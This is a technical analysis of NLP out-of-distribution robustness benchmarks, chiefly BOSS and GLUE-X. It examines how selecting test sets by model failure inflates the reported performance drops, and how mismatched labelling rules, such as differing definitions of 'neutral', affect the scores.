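Their detailed results also list the model with the smallest drop on each split. On 15 classification splits, that drop was at most 3 points. One of these was a fact-checking split on which the model scored only 79% on its own source. The other 14 are below, with accuracy in percent.

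| Trained on | Tested on | Model with the smallest drop | Source score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 92.43 | 94.89 |
| IMDb | Yelp | OPT-125M | 89.14 | 91.04 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-base | 91.41 | 91.09 |
| IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | DeBERTa-v3-base | 91.41 | 89.56 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | T5-11B | 95.99 | 97.45 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | T5-11B | 95.99 | 95.73 |
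| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 90.79 | 90.15 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | T5-11B | 95.99 | 95.30 |
| MNLI | HANS, general word overlap | DeBERTa-v3-base | 89.66 | 98.48 |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.46 | 90.16 |
| SNLI | HANS, general word overlap | T5-11B | 92.13 | 98.95 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics, genitives and partitives | T5-Base | 90.11 | 91.67 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics, double negation | T5-3B | 92.16 | 92.86 |
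| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics, nominalisation | T5-11B | 92.13 | 89.29 |

NLI Diagnostics is a collection of sentence pairs sorted by the grammar or reasoning they test. Twelve of these models scored above 90% on their own source, and the other two scored within a point of 90%.

The list supports the complaint about easy tests mainly for sentiment. It includes eight of the eleven sentiment splits with an OOD test set. Two of the other three start from Yelp, and the best models lost only about 4 points on them. SST-2 to Rotten Tomatoes is hardly a shift, since SST's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes website. But SST-2 to Yelp is also on the list, even though SST and Yelp were the least similar pair in the BOSS comparison.

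In question answering, no model kept an F1 score above 90 on its source dataset while doing about as well on another. Among models trained on SQuAD, the smallest drops were 25 points on NewsQA, 32 on SearchQA (quiz questions with web pages as passages) and 37 on RACE (school reading exams). Earlier researchers reported large losses between question-answering datasets, and their tests evidently did not become trivial for later models.

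Other tasks had large failures too:

- **Paraphrase:** On QQP, where a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, T5-11B scored 92.1%. On the version of PAWS built from QQP, it scored 50.8%.
- **NLI:** On DNLI, which consists of sentences from dialogues, the smallest drop was 15 points for models trained on MNLI and 31 for those trained on SNLI. On the three parts of ANLI, the best scores ranged from 49.6% to 66.0%.
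- **Sentiment:** On tweets, the smallest drop for a model trained on IMDb was 8 points, to 81.3%.

That score on tweets is much higher than the 49.9% the Amazon model got on SemEval in BOSS, although Gupta and colleagues took their tweets from a later round of the same competition. IMDb has no neutral label, so the two scores come from different versions of the task and different models.

### One passing model out of nineteen

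The main weakness of the list is that a split needs only one passing model out of 19. Suppose a shift really costs every model 5 points, and the measured drop varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Any one model then has a 9% chance of appearing to lose 3 points or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 19 models does so is

$$1-(1-0.091)^{19}\approx 0.84$$

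Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging three training runs for all but the largest models. If the variation came only from training, averaging would lower the chance in this example to about 18%. They also used a stricter rule for the headline figure, considering only the five models with the best source scores.

Luck is unlikely to explain the sentiment results, because those test sets are large. With 10,000 reviews and 95% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is only 0.2 points. Luck is a bigger concern for NLI Diagnostics. The score of 89.29% on nominalisation matches 25 correct answers out of 28. If the test has 28 pairs, one answer changes the score by 3.6 points, which is more than the permitted drop.

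The list also depends on a cutoff of 3 points, though few researchers would call a test easy at a drop of 2.9 points and suitable at 3.1. Five more classification splits just missed the list, with drops between 3.03 and 3.30 points. They include SNLI to MNLI, on which T5-3B fell from 92.2% to 88.9%.

Looking for the smallest drop also favours models with poor source scores. T5-Large scored only 21.8 F1 on NewsQA after training on it, but 87.9 on SQuAD. Its source drop of −66 points probably reflects a problem with NewsQA or the training more than robustness. Gupta and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B with a few examples and found that 40% of 52 splits were questionable for it. But in one comparison it scored 46.7% on MNLI and 50.0% on each part of HANS, no better than guessing. Its score did not fall under the shift because it had hardly learned the task.

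For these reasons, the list works best as evidence that a model can overcome a shift. If T5-11B can learn from SST-2 and lose less than a point on IMDb, a large drop between those two datasets isn't inevitable. But the result doesn't show how much another model would lose.

### Three decisions about MNLI-mismatched

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a test set is shifted at all. MNLI, for example, has a "matched" test set with the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one with genres that the training data leaves out. Both sets came from the same collection procedure.

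Yang and colleagues include MNLI-mismatched in GLUE-X as one of three shifted test sets for MNLI, alongside SNLI and SICK. Yuan and colleagues leave it out of BOSS because they consider it too similar to MNLI. Gupta and colleagues mark it as in-domain in their list of test sets, but later in the same paper they describe it as an OOD set that models already handle well and criticise GLUE-X for including it.

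Gupta and colleagues report that T5-3B, trained on SNLI and therefore on neither group of MNLI genres, scored 88.86% on the matched set and 88.87% on the mismatched one, so the two sets seem equally difficult. They also used a harder selection of examples from each set, on which the best scores were 88.4% for matched and 88.2% for mismatched. It seems that a good model can apply what it learned to the new genres, and that its success doesn't depend on the new examples being easier.

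MNLI-mismatched is probably a mild shift, because the texts change but the labels and the collection procedure stay the same. It is a reasonable test of whether an NLI model can handle a new genre, but a poor test of how it performs on contracts or tweets. Averaging it with SNLI and SICK makes the overall drop look smaller, but leaving it out hides a kind of shift that models handle well.

Good results alone can't justify calling a test in-domain. If researchers relabelled every shift that models overcame as in-domain, only the shifts on which models failed would remain, and robustness would be impossible to demonstrate. BOSS partly runs this risk, because Yuan and colleagues gave priority to datasets that caused large drops in performance.

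### A weak test or a robust model

A small drop may mean that the test is too weak to reveal a problem or that the model is robust. Gupta and colleagues suggest both readings. They liken a model that scores nearly the same on source and shifted data to an ideal robust classifier, but they also treat the existence of such a model as a reason to stop using the split.

Results from weaker models help to distinguish a mild shift from a robust model. If a model that only counts words also loses no accuracy, the shift is too mild to measure much. But in 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues' word-counting model lost more accuracy than BERT on the shift from SST-2 to IMDb. By 2023, T5-11B was losing only 0.7 points on that shift, compared with BERT's 4.4. Film reviews had not become easier, so the improvement must have come mostly from the models. T5-11B's small loss is therefore not evidence that the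 split was too easy for the models tested in 2020.

HANS is an even clearer case. BERT usually got the word-overlap pairs wrong in the half where the shortcut fails. DeBERTa-v3-base scored 98.48% on all of the word-overlap pairs, so it must have answered at least about 97% of that half correctly. The test was not too easy, since BERT failed it so badly, and DeBERTa had an ability that BERT lacked. But the improvement was quite narrow, because the best scores on the other two parts of HANS were only about 70% and 71%.

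Researchers can also change the details that should determine the answer and see whether the model's answer changes too. Some versions of IMDb contain reviews that people edited lightly to reverse the opinion. A model that relied on loosely related words, such as the name of a popular genre, should do badly on them. The best sentiment models scored 94.5% on one such set and 95.7% on another, at most about 2 points below their scores on the source data. This makes it more likely that the small drops in their scores between review sites reflect a real ability to recognise opinions.

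Duplicate-question detection shows the opposite. OPT-125M, a small model trained on QQP, had the smallest drop of the 19 models when tested on paraphrases from Twitter, falling from 88.8% to 85.6%. Gupta and colleagues also gave the models CheckList, a set of 53 simple tests of basic skills for this task, and OPT-125M scored lowest, at 51%. A researcher with only the Twitter result might have called it the most robust of the group.

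## What happens when test sets are chosen because models fail on them

To avoid easy tests, Yuan and colleagues made difficulty one of their criteria for choosing datasets. For each task in their BOSS benchmark, they trained a model, tested it on all the candidate datasets and prioritized those on which it did badly. This produced a hard benchmark, but it also made large performance drops nearly certain, at least for models like the ones they used.

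### Four steps to a hard test suite

The code repository for BOSS, *ood nlp* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), lists three principles. The training set should teach a model enough to handle the task, the datasets should come from varied sources, and the shifts should be challenging. In practice the selection had four steps:

1. Choose a large and varied training set. Civil Comments, for example, was the only toxicity dataset with more than 10,000 examples of each class.
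2. Keep at most one test set from each source of text. HSOL and Implicit Hate both consist of tweets, so only one could stay. Yuan and colleagues kept Implicit Hate because its indirect abuse is harder to detect.
3. Remove test sets whose texts closely resemble the training texts, as measured by SimCSE.
4. Of the remaining sets, keep the three that cause the largest drops.

The result was five tasks with four datasets each. One task, named entity recognition, is to find the names in a text and say whether each belongs to a person, an organisation, a place or something else.

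| Task | Training set | Test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon (product reviews) | DynaSent (sentences selected or written to be hard for models), SemEval (tweets), SST (sentences from film reviews) |
| Toxic comment detection | Civil Comments (online comments) | AdvCivil (altered comments), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written text) |
| NLI | MNLI (ten kinds of English) | ANLI (hypotheses written to fool models), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (examples made by crowdworkers and a model) |
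| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal documents), WNUT (social media posts) |
| Question answering | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdversarialQA (questions written to fool models), NewsQA (CNN articles), SearchQA (quiz questions with web pages) |

The first preprint appeared in June 2023. That December, Yuan and colleagues presented a version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with the same number of tasks and datasets and the same claims in its abstract.

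Yuan and colleagues wanted each task to include an adversarial dataset, one built to make models fail. They found none for toxicity, so they made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments. Three annotators removed examples that no longer made sense or no longer matched their label, which left 823. Named entity recognition was the only task without an adversarial dataset.

Yuan and colleagues waived the resemblance step for AdversarialQA, AdvCivil and WANLI, reasoning that a dataset derived from the training set will resemble it. Each of the three is the candidate most similar to its training set. AdvCivil has a similarity score of 95.17 with Civil Comments, and WANLI scores 85.23 with MNLI, whereas SNLI was excluded with a score of only 47.42. Their reasoning explains the high scores, but the texts are still similar. Resemblance was a poor guide to difficulty anyway,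 so the exceptions probably did little harm to the suite, but they show that Yuan and colleagues usually favored difficulty when the two criteria conflicted.

### How much the selection raised the average drop

Yuan and colleagues published their model's scores on both the chosen and the rejected candidates, so anyone can compare the two groups. The averages below are this report's own calculations from those scores. They are in accuracy points for the first three tasks and F1 points for the other two.

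| Task | Candidate test sets | Average drop, all candidates | Average drop, chosen three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 6 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Toxic comment detection | 7 | 14.9 | 23.8 |
| NLI | 7 | 26.5 | 43.9 |
| Named entity recognition | 4 | 22.6 | 25.7 |
| Question answering | 7 | 28.4 | 42.3 |

Across the five tasks, the average drop is 21.7 points for all candidate datasets and 33.8 for the chosen ones. In four tasks, the chosen datasets are exactly the three with the lowest scores, so Yuan and colleagues would have chosen the same ones by score alone, without considering source or resemblance. In the fifth, named entity recognition, they rejected CrossNER because it comes from Wikipedia, like the training set, even though the model scored lower on it (66.6) than on CoNLL (69.1), which they chose.

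Removing the easiest datasets, the last step, caused only part of the increase in the average drop. In NLI, removing two datasets for resemblance raised the average drop from 26.5 to 31.4 points, and removing the two easiest of the remaining five raised it to 43.9, so the last step accounts for about 70% of the increase. Its share is similar in question answering and about half in toxicity. In named entity recognition, it removed nothing because only three candidates were left.

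In sentiment analysis, the average drop depends heavily on the choice between similar datasets. SST closely resembles IMDb, and DynaSent resembles Yelp. Keeping only one of each pair makes sense, but BOSS includes the harder one both times. If it had used IMDb and Yelp instead, alongside SemEval, the average drop would have been 13.7 points rather than 33.5.

Part of this gap comes from differences in the number of classes. The sentiment datasets DSC and IMDb and the NLI datasets BioNLI and DocNLI have two classes instead of three. Without these four, the average drop over the candidates is 25.5 points for sentiment and 31.9 for NLI. The chosen sets are still harder, by 8 and 12 points. The same correction isn't possible for named entity recognition, because all the candidates have fewer entity types than the training set.

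The paper is also inconsistent about which models produced these figures. The table headings refer to the large versions of T5 and DeBERTa, while parts of the text refer to the smaller "base" versions. For toxicity, another table lists different scores for what should be the same model. With those scores, the average drop on the chosen sets would be 29.1 points rather than 23.8.

Most of the large drops in BOSS come from ordinary datasets on which the model happened to do badly, rather than from adversarial ones. Without the adversarial dataset DynaSent, the average drop on the chosen sentiment sets would be 28.4 points. Without ANLI, the average NLI drop would be 39.2 points, and without AdversarialQA, the average question-answering drop would hardly change.

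Choosing the hardest sets raises the average even if there is nothing unusual about the model. Suppose that the drops on seven candidates vary independently around a mean of $\mu$ points, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected average of the three largest is

$$\mu + \frac{1.35+0.76+0.35}{3}\,\sigma \approx \mu+0.82\,\sigma$$

If $\mu$ is 20 and $\sigma$ is 15, the average drop on the chosen sets will be about 32 points. The extra 12 points reflect how much the candidates differ and don't measure how well the model handles a typical one.

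### A low score that the selection guarantees

Bowman and Dahl (2021) had objected to this kind of evaluation two years earlier, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They agreed that popular benchmarks had become too easy and that high-scoring models still had serious faults. But they argued that moving to adversarial, out-of-distribution test sets only ensured that current models would do badly, and obscured the abilities researchers wanted to measure.

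The main concern was adversarial filtering, in which researchers collect many examples and keep the ones that some model gets wrong. The filter may remove whole kinds of language that the model handles well, even if they are essential to the task. The test then can't measure whether a new model still handles them well.

Filtering can also favor a model that makes different mistakes from the model used to filter, even if it makes just as many. Suppose models A and B each answer 90% of 10,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If a researcher builds a test from the 1,000 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on it and B scores about 90%.

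This objection applies most directly to the adversarial datasets in BOSS. Yuan and colleagues selected whole datasets rather than single examples, so SemEval, SST, ContractNLI and NewsQA still contain whatever easy examples their creators collected. A better model won't necessarily fail on them. But selecting datasets this way guaranteed a low average score for the model used to choose them, and probably for similar models too.

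Yuan and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl in support of making tests hard. The citation is partly fair, since Bowman and Dahl did ask for benchmarks that were "much harder and/or much larger". However, they wanted these benchmarks to take their test data from the same source as the training data. They also wanted each benchmark to cover the full range of language that the task requires, and picking datasets because models score low on them doesn't ensure that.

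### Old failures and new models

Bowman later examined how other researchers cited such results. One example is adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang published in 2017. The best system they tested, ReasoNet, scored 81 F1 on SQuAD but 39 and 50 on two sets of altered passages. By 2019, XLNet-Base scored 89 on SQuAD and 69 and 77 on the altered sets, about halving the errors on them. A 2020 paper by Linzen still cited the original result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

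Part of the problem was that analysis papers often lagged behind new models. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen analysis papers about pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A survey of the literature would therefore report the successes of new models alongside the failures of old ones. On a small test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, for example, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa scored 96%.

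Other papers did not mention how the test set was made. For instance, Talmor and colleagues cited ANLI results in 2020 to support the claim that language models ignore negation. But ANLI's writers were trying to fool a particular model, so a low score for that model was part of the design. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

Bowman supports this with a thought experiment about people. Careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority label because a sentence has more than one reasonable reading. On a test set containing only one annotator's disagreements, that annotator would score 0%, but nobody would conclude that the annotator couldn't read.

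"Meaningless" seems too strong a word for many of the sets in BOSS, because they weren't built to make a model fail. It fits ANLI better, where the MNLI model scored 36.2%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. That score shows that the model failed on these examples, but not that it had learned almost nothing about inference. Bowman also says that comparing models on adversarial sets is a largely separate issue.

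Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether much better models exist, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one. For BOSS, it would be misleading to report that T5 loses 33.5 points when the source of the reviews changes without adding that the figure comes from the three of six candidate datasets on which T5 scored lowest.

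### Whether the test is fair to the model that shaped it

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial test sets are especially hard for the model used to build them. They used 18 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on two NLI datasets and two multiple-choice commonsense reasoning datasets.

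They removed easy examples with an algorithm called AFLite. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune one model, the adversary, on a small part of the training data.
2. Use the adversary to turn each example into a list of numbers.
3. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of those lists.
4. Remove the test examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeat with what is left.

Phang and colleagues then took all 18 models, fine-tuned separately on the full training data, and tested them on the remaining examples. Filtering with a stronger adversary generally left a harder test. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model.

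The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. This may mean that the filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models. It may also be due to the low scores. On the hardest NLI sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Either way, small differences on such a test are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

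Models did especially badly when they shared a pretrained base with the adversary. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in ANLI, built with BERT and RoBERTa as adversaries, and in AdversarialQA, built with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They had too few datasets of this kind to say firmly how large the effect usually is.

Filtering also kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Suppose, for example, that 5 of 100 examples have wrong labels, and a model's answers match 90 of the labels. If its 10 apparent mistakes include all 5 wrong labels, half the labels in a test made from those mistakes will be wrong, compared with 5% in the original. Disagreement doesn't always mean that a label is wrong, but a score based mostly on disputed examples is hard to interpret.

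Yuan and colleagues did something similar with whole datasets. They used T5 and DeBERTa to help pick the test sets for BOSS, then used models from the same two families to evaluate methods for improving robustness. If some of the chosen sets are harder for T5 than for other models, BOSS will make T5 look less robust than it is relative to those models. The bias is probably smaller than with AFLite, because a dataset of several thousand examples is less closely fitted to one model's mistakes than examples selected individually. To measure it, researchers could repeat the selection with an unrelated model and see whether they get the same fifteen test sets.

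### Why researchers still need hard tests

The best defence of the BOSS rule is that researchers can't measure progress on a test that models have nearly solved. By 2021, models had approached or exceeded human scores on all nine tasks in GLUE. Its successor, SuperGLUE, also selected tasks partly by a model's failures. It had to leave out most of the tasks that researchers submitted because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Bowman and Dahl reported that later models had effectively solved SuperGLUE's eight tasks too.

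Nearly solved tests need many more examples. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does an improvement from 98% to 98.1%. The number of examples needed to detect a change of $\delta$ at accuracy $p$ is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

This gives 1,600 examples for the change at 80% and 19,600 at 98%, about twelve times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate the increase at about a hundred times. Either would be expensive, since they estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. Harder examples are a cheaper way to distinguish good models if the labels are reliable.

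Rare failures can also matter much more than their effect on average accuracy suggests. The toxicity model scored 87.2% on ordinary comments and 57.5% on AdvCivil's altered ones. If 1% of a website's comments were altered like this, the model's overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 points. But the people who alter their comments may be the most determined to get abuse past the filter, and the website's owner would want to know that they often succeed. Testing on AdvCivil reveals these failures, which an average over typical comments would hide.

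### Methods can be compared, but typical losses cannot

These arguments justify using BOSS to find out whether a method helps on hard shifts. Suppose two versions of a model score the same on Amazon reviews, but one scores eight points higher on tweets, film reviews and DynaSent. That version handles these shifts better, regardless of how Yuan and colleagues chose them. The comparison is most convincing when both versions start from the same pretrained model, because any bias against that model then affects them about equally.

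Even so, BOSS could miss drops in performance on easier shifts. A method that gained five points on tweets but lost five on Yelp reviews would look like an improvement, because Yelp is not in the suite. The test set from the training source would reveal only some of these losses.

BOSS can't show how much accuracy a model typically loses under a shift. To estimate that, a researcher has to say which sources of text the model will meet and how often. If $w_s$ is the share of texts from source $s$, and $d_s$ is the drop on that source, then

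$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_s w_s d_s$$

The BOSS average for sentiment gives a weight of one third to each of the three largest drops and zero to the rest. A company whose texts were 80% Yelp reviews and 20% tweets would use different weights. With the scores of the Amazon model, its expected loss would be

$$0.8\times1.7+0.2\times41.0\approx 9.6\ \text{points}$$

That is less than a third of the BOSS average of 33.5. A company that only classified tweets would lose 41 points, more than the BOSS average. The average over all six candidates wouldn't suit either company, because it depends on which public datasets happened to exist.

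Readers can easily miss this limit in the 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models*, which introduces OOD benchmarks as tests against the natural shifts that models encounter in the real world, then presents BOSS as a more challenging suite of this kind. BOSS does contain natural shifts, such as the one from product reviews to tweets, but Yuan and colleagues chose them for their difficulty and did not measure how often they occur in practice.

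## Whether mismatched labels exaggerated the failures

Much of the case that earlier tests understated robustness is that some shifted datasets follow different labelling rules from the training data. This may apply to BOSS too, because picking the datasets with the lowest scores could mean picking some that score low because of their labels.

Researchers have documented many conflicts between labels, especially in detecting online abuse. Far fewer researchers have measured how many points those conflicts lower a model's score. The most detailed evidence concerns the word "neutral" in sentiment analysis.

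### Merged labels, changed rules and different formats

Some mismatches arise when researchers map different label sets onto one. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so to score an MNLI model on HANS, they count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed". This conversion is fairly clean, because in both cases the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, but it also makes the task slightly easier. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 MNLI pairs correctly, and 4 of its 10 mistakes confuse "neutral" with "contradiction". With those labels merged, it gets 94 right. The drop in accuracy from MNLI to HANS should therefore be measured from 94%, because measuring it from 90% makes the model look more robust than it is.

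Other conversions require more judgement. Tweets in HSOL are labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Yuan and colleagues counted the first two categories as toxic. If they had counted merely offensive tweets as benign, the same model could have had a very different score. In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues rounded SICK's similarity ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4 to test models trained on STS-B, another set of rated sentence pairs. That probably did little harm, because the score is a correlation, which stays the same if every rating is one point lower.

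A mismatch is harder to notice when two datasets use the same name for different things, as SNLI and SICK seem to do with "contradiction". "Paraphrase" is another example. Yang and colleagues take models trained on MRPC's pairs of news sentences and test them on QQP's pairs of questions, and vice versa. A label for sentences with the same meaning may not suit duplicate questions. "How do I learn French?" and "What is the best way to learn French quickly?" could count as duplicates because one answer would serve both, although only one mentions speed. Yang and colleagues required each test set to have the same label types as the training set, but this only guarantees matching names.

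Formats can differ as well. In question answering, annotators may disagree about how much text to mark. If a model answers "1932" and the official answer is "1932 after eight years of work", the model has included one of six words. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/6, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2\times 1\times \frac{1}{6}}{1+\frac{1}{6}}\approx 0.29$$

and its exact-match score is zero, although most people would accept the answer.

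Yuan and colleagues converted all their question-answering datasets to SQuAD's format. They say TriviaQA's questions can't be answered directly by marking part of the passage, yet the SQuAD model had an F1 score of 73 on it. Passages range from about 115 words in AdversarialQA to 673 in TriviaQA, but the rank correlation between passage length and score over the seven datasets is only −0.14, so passage length doesn't explain which datasets were hard. The published scores don't show how much answer length mattered.

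### What counts as abuse

Researchers who study abusive language have often complained about conflicting labels. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler and Wanner (2020) compared the categories in six datasets and found that dataset creators define equivalent concepts in many different ways, which makes most of the public datasets incompatible.

The problem has persisted. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that very few computer-science papers on hate speech state which definition they use. It defines hate speech as abusive language aimed at specific groups, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane language, whether or not it is abusive. Under these definitions, swearing about the weather is toxic but not hateful, while a polite claim that an ethnic group is naturally stupid is hate speech but isn't toxic, because it contains no vulgar or profane language.

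Even the number of labels varies between datasets. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) examined 18 English datasets, including one with four yes-or-no labels and another with 53, along with 11 numerical ratings.

Similar texts can therefore receive different labels. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) cites two sentences, from different datasets, that both direct vulgar language and imagery at politicians. Annotators labelled only one hateful.

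Two datasets can also differ when their annotators agree on the definition, because their creators combine the votes differently. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) contrasts a dataset based on majority votes with one by Gao and Huang, who counted a statement as hate speech if a single annotator did. Suppose three annotators judge a borderline comment independently, and each has a 30% chance of finding it hateful. The chance that the comment gets the label is

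$$3(0.3)^2(0.7)+(0.3)^3\approx 0.22 \quad\text{by majority vote}$$

$$1-(0.7)^3\approx 0.66 \quad\text{if one vote is enough}$$

A model that had learned the majority rule perfectly would be wrong about many such comments in the other dataset.

Relabelling has not been an easy fix. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) relabelled three toxic-text datasets and allowed each text to have several labels. This could increase agreement with outside machine-learning annotators, but it did not guarantee better agreement between people. *Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023) relabelled existing datasets under alternative definitions, and the annotators' agreement remained very inconsistent. These findings suggest that some abuse datasets have no clear rule for a model to learn, let alone transfer, but they don't measure how many points a model loses when the rule changes.

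The toxicity-detection results in BOSS give the mismatch explanation only mixed support, because the size of the drop doesn't follow the datasets' definitions in any obvious way. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Civil Comments, counting a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. The model lost 12.7 points on AbuseAnalyzer and 23.4 on Implicit Hate. Both of those test for hate, so the losses could come from the difference between "toxic" and "hateful". But the model lost only 6.7 points on Hate Speech, a set of forum posts with a similar hate label, and 11.2 on HSOL, where tweets that are merely offensive also count as toxic.

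### Label errors are a different problem

A label is an error if it breaks the dataset's own labeling rule. For example, *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) cites two studies that found retweets of the same tweet with different labels in one widely used dataset. At least one of those labels must be an error, because no definition of hate speech could make both right.

Errors lower every model's score, including that of a model trained on the same dataset. If a fraction $e$ of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, a model whose true accuracy is $a$ will score

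$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e = a-e(2a-1)$$

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, random errors in 5% of the labels lower its measured accuracy by 4 points, and errors in 15% lower it by 12. If 5% of the labels are wrong in both the training source and the shifted dataset, the measured drop between them stays roughly the same, because both scores fall by similar amounts. Random label errors exaggerate the failure to transfer only when the shifted dataset has more of them than the source.

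### Four meanings of "neutral"

Most of the sentiment datasets in BOSS use the same three labels, positive, negative and neutral, but their creators decided what was neutral in quite different ways.

In the Amazon and Yelp datasets, a neutral text is a three-star review. Some customers give three stars because they have no strong feelings, and others because they loved the food but hated the waiter. SST's labels come from readers who rated each sentence. In the BOSS version, these ratings run from 0 to 1, and Yuan and colleagues labeled the middle fifth of that range neutral.

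The tweets come from a competition described in *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019). Five annotators rated each tweet on a five-point scale. The organisers labelled tweets that express no opinion "neutral", because annotators in earlier years could not reliably tell them from neutral ones. If at least three annotators agreed, the tweet got their label. Otherwise, the organisers converted the ratings to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged them. They did this for 7,928 of the 20,632 test tweets (38%). A tweet that two people called positive, two negative and one neutral averages zero, so it became neutral.

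The rule had also changed over time. QCRI's *Task Description* for an earlier round of the competition told annotators to choose the stronger sentiment when a message expressed both positive and negative sentiment.

*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) has the narrowest definition of neutral. Crowdworkers chose between positive, negative, mixed and no sentiment, and only "no sentiment" counts as neutral, as in "I scheduled the work for 3 weeks later". The test data excludes mixed sentences and any sentence on which fewer than four of five workers agreed, so the split tweet labeled neutral in SemEval would not appear in it.

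| Dataset | Who chose the label | What "neutral" covers | What happens to mixed opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Yelp | The reviewer | Three stars | Often neutral |
| SST | Readers | The middle fifth of a rating scale | Often neutral |
| SemEval | Five annotators | Neutral ratings, tweets without an opinion, and ratings that average out near zero | Neutral if the ratings cancel out |
| DynaSent | Five crowdworkers | No sign of the author's opinion | A separate label, absent from the test data |
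| IMDb, DSC | The reviewer | No neutral class | Positive or negative, if included |

Potts and colleagues compared two of these rules by having their crowdworkers relabel SST's development set. Of the 229 sentences labeled neutral in SST, only 44 (19%) kept that label. The workers labeled 64 of the others positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and reached no majority on the remaining 25. Far more of the positive sentences (83%) and negative sentences (84%) kept their labels, and only seven sentences switched between positive and negative.

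This is one of the few results that allow an estimate in points. Imagine someone who follows DynaSent's rule perfectly and takes a test with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral SST sentences. Even with every positive and negative sentence right, that person would score about

$$\frac{100+100+19}{3}\approx 73\%$$

If models guessed "neutral" for all the mixed and undecided sentences, they would get 47% of the neutral class right and score about 82% overall, so the mismatched labels alone would lower their scores a lot.

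The estimate applies to DynaSent and SST, but BOSS trains on Amazon reviews. Three stars on Amazon and the middle of a reader's scale in SST probably resemble each other more than either resembles "no sentiment" in DynaSent. So the gap between Amazon and DynaSent may be about as large as the one Potts and colleagues found, but nobody has relabelled Amazon reviews to check.

Potts and colleagues also found signs of the conflict in a model's behaviour. They took a version of RoBERTa trained on Amazon, Yelp, SST and two other review datasets, and fine-tuned it on increasing amounts of DynaSent data. Its F1 score for neutral sentences rose steadily on DynaSent and fell sharply on all three older datasets they tested, while its scores for positive and negative sentences stayed high. They think the different meanings of "neutral" are largely responsible, which is the most natural explanation.

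However, not every low score for "neutral" comes from a change of rule. Before this extra training, the model already had F1 scores of only 44 to 59 for the neutral class on test data from SST, Yelp and Amazon, compared with 84 to 91 for the other two classes. It had trained on all three sources, so it had already had the chance to learn their rules. The neutral class in those datasets is muddled, which makes it hard to predict.

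### How much of the BOSS results "neutral" could explain

The scores in BOSS fit these definitions well. The Amazon model scored between 89% and 96% on the datasets that share its rule or have no neutral class, 75% on SST, and only 47% to 50% on DynaSent and SemEval. A reader could easily conclude that the suite's hardest sentiment tests are hard because of their labels.

The three datasets with their own versions of "neutral" are also the three with short texts, so we can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of length using the scores. The tweets also differ from product reviews in vocabulary and style. Potts and colleagues chose DynaSent's test sentences so that their RoBERTa models would do no better than guessing. T5 would probably have done badly on those sentences whatever "neutral" meant.

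Simple arithmetic puts a limit on the explanation. Yuan and colleagues balanced the classes, so a third of the SemEval texts are neutral. If the model got every one of them wrong, it must have got

$$\frac{49.9}{66.7}\approx 75\%$$

of the positive and negative tweets right to reach its overall score. If it did better on neutral tweets, it did even worse on the others. For DynaSent, the corresponding figure is 71%. On Amazon, the model was right about 91% of the time, so neutral texts can't account for the whole drop on either dataset.

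A mismatch could still affect the positive and negative texts, because the training data had no two-star or four-star reviews. A mildly positive tweet resembles a four-star review, and its closest match in the training data may be the neutral reviews. Mild opinions are very common in SemEval. When annotators rated sentiment towards each tweet's topic, they gave the milder grade in about 95% of the positive ratings and 94% of the negative ones.

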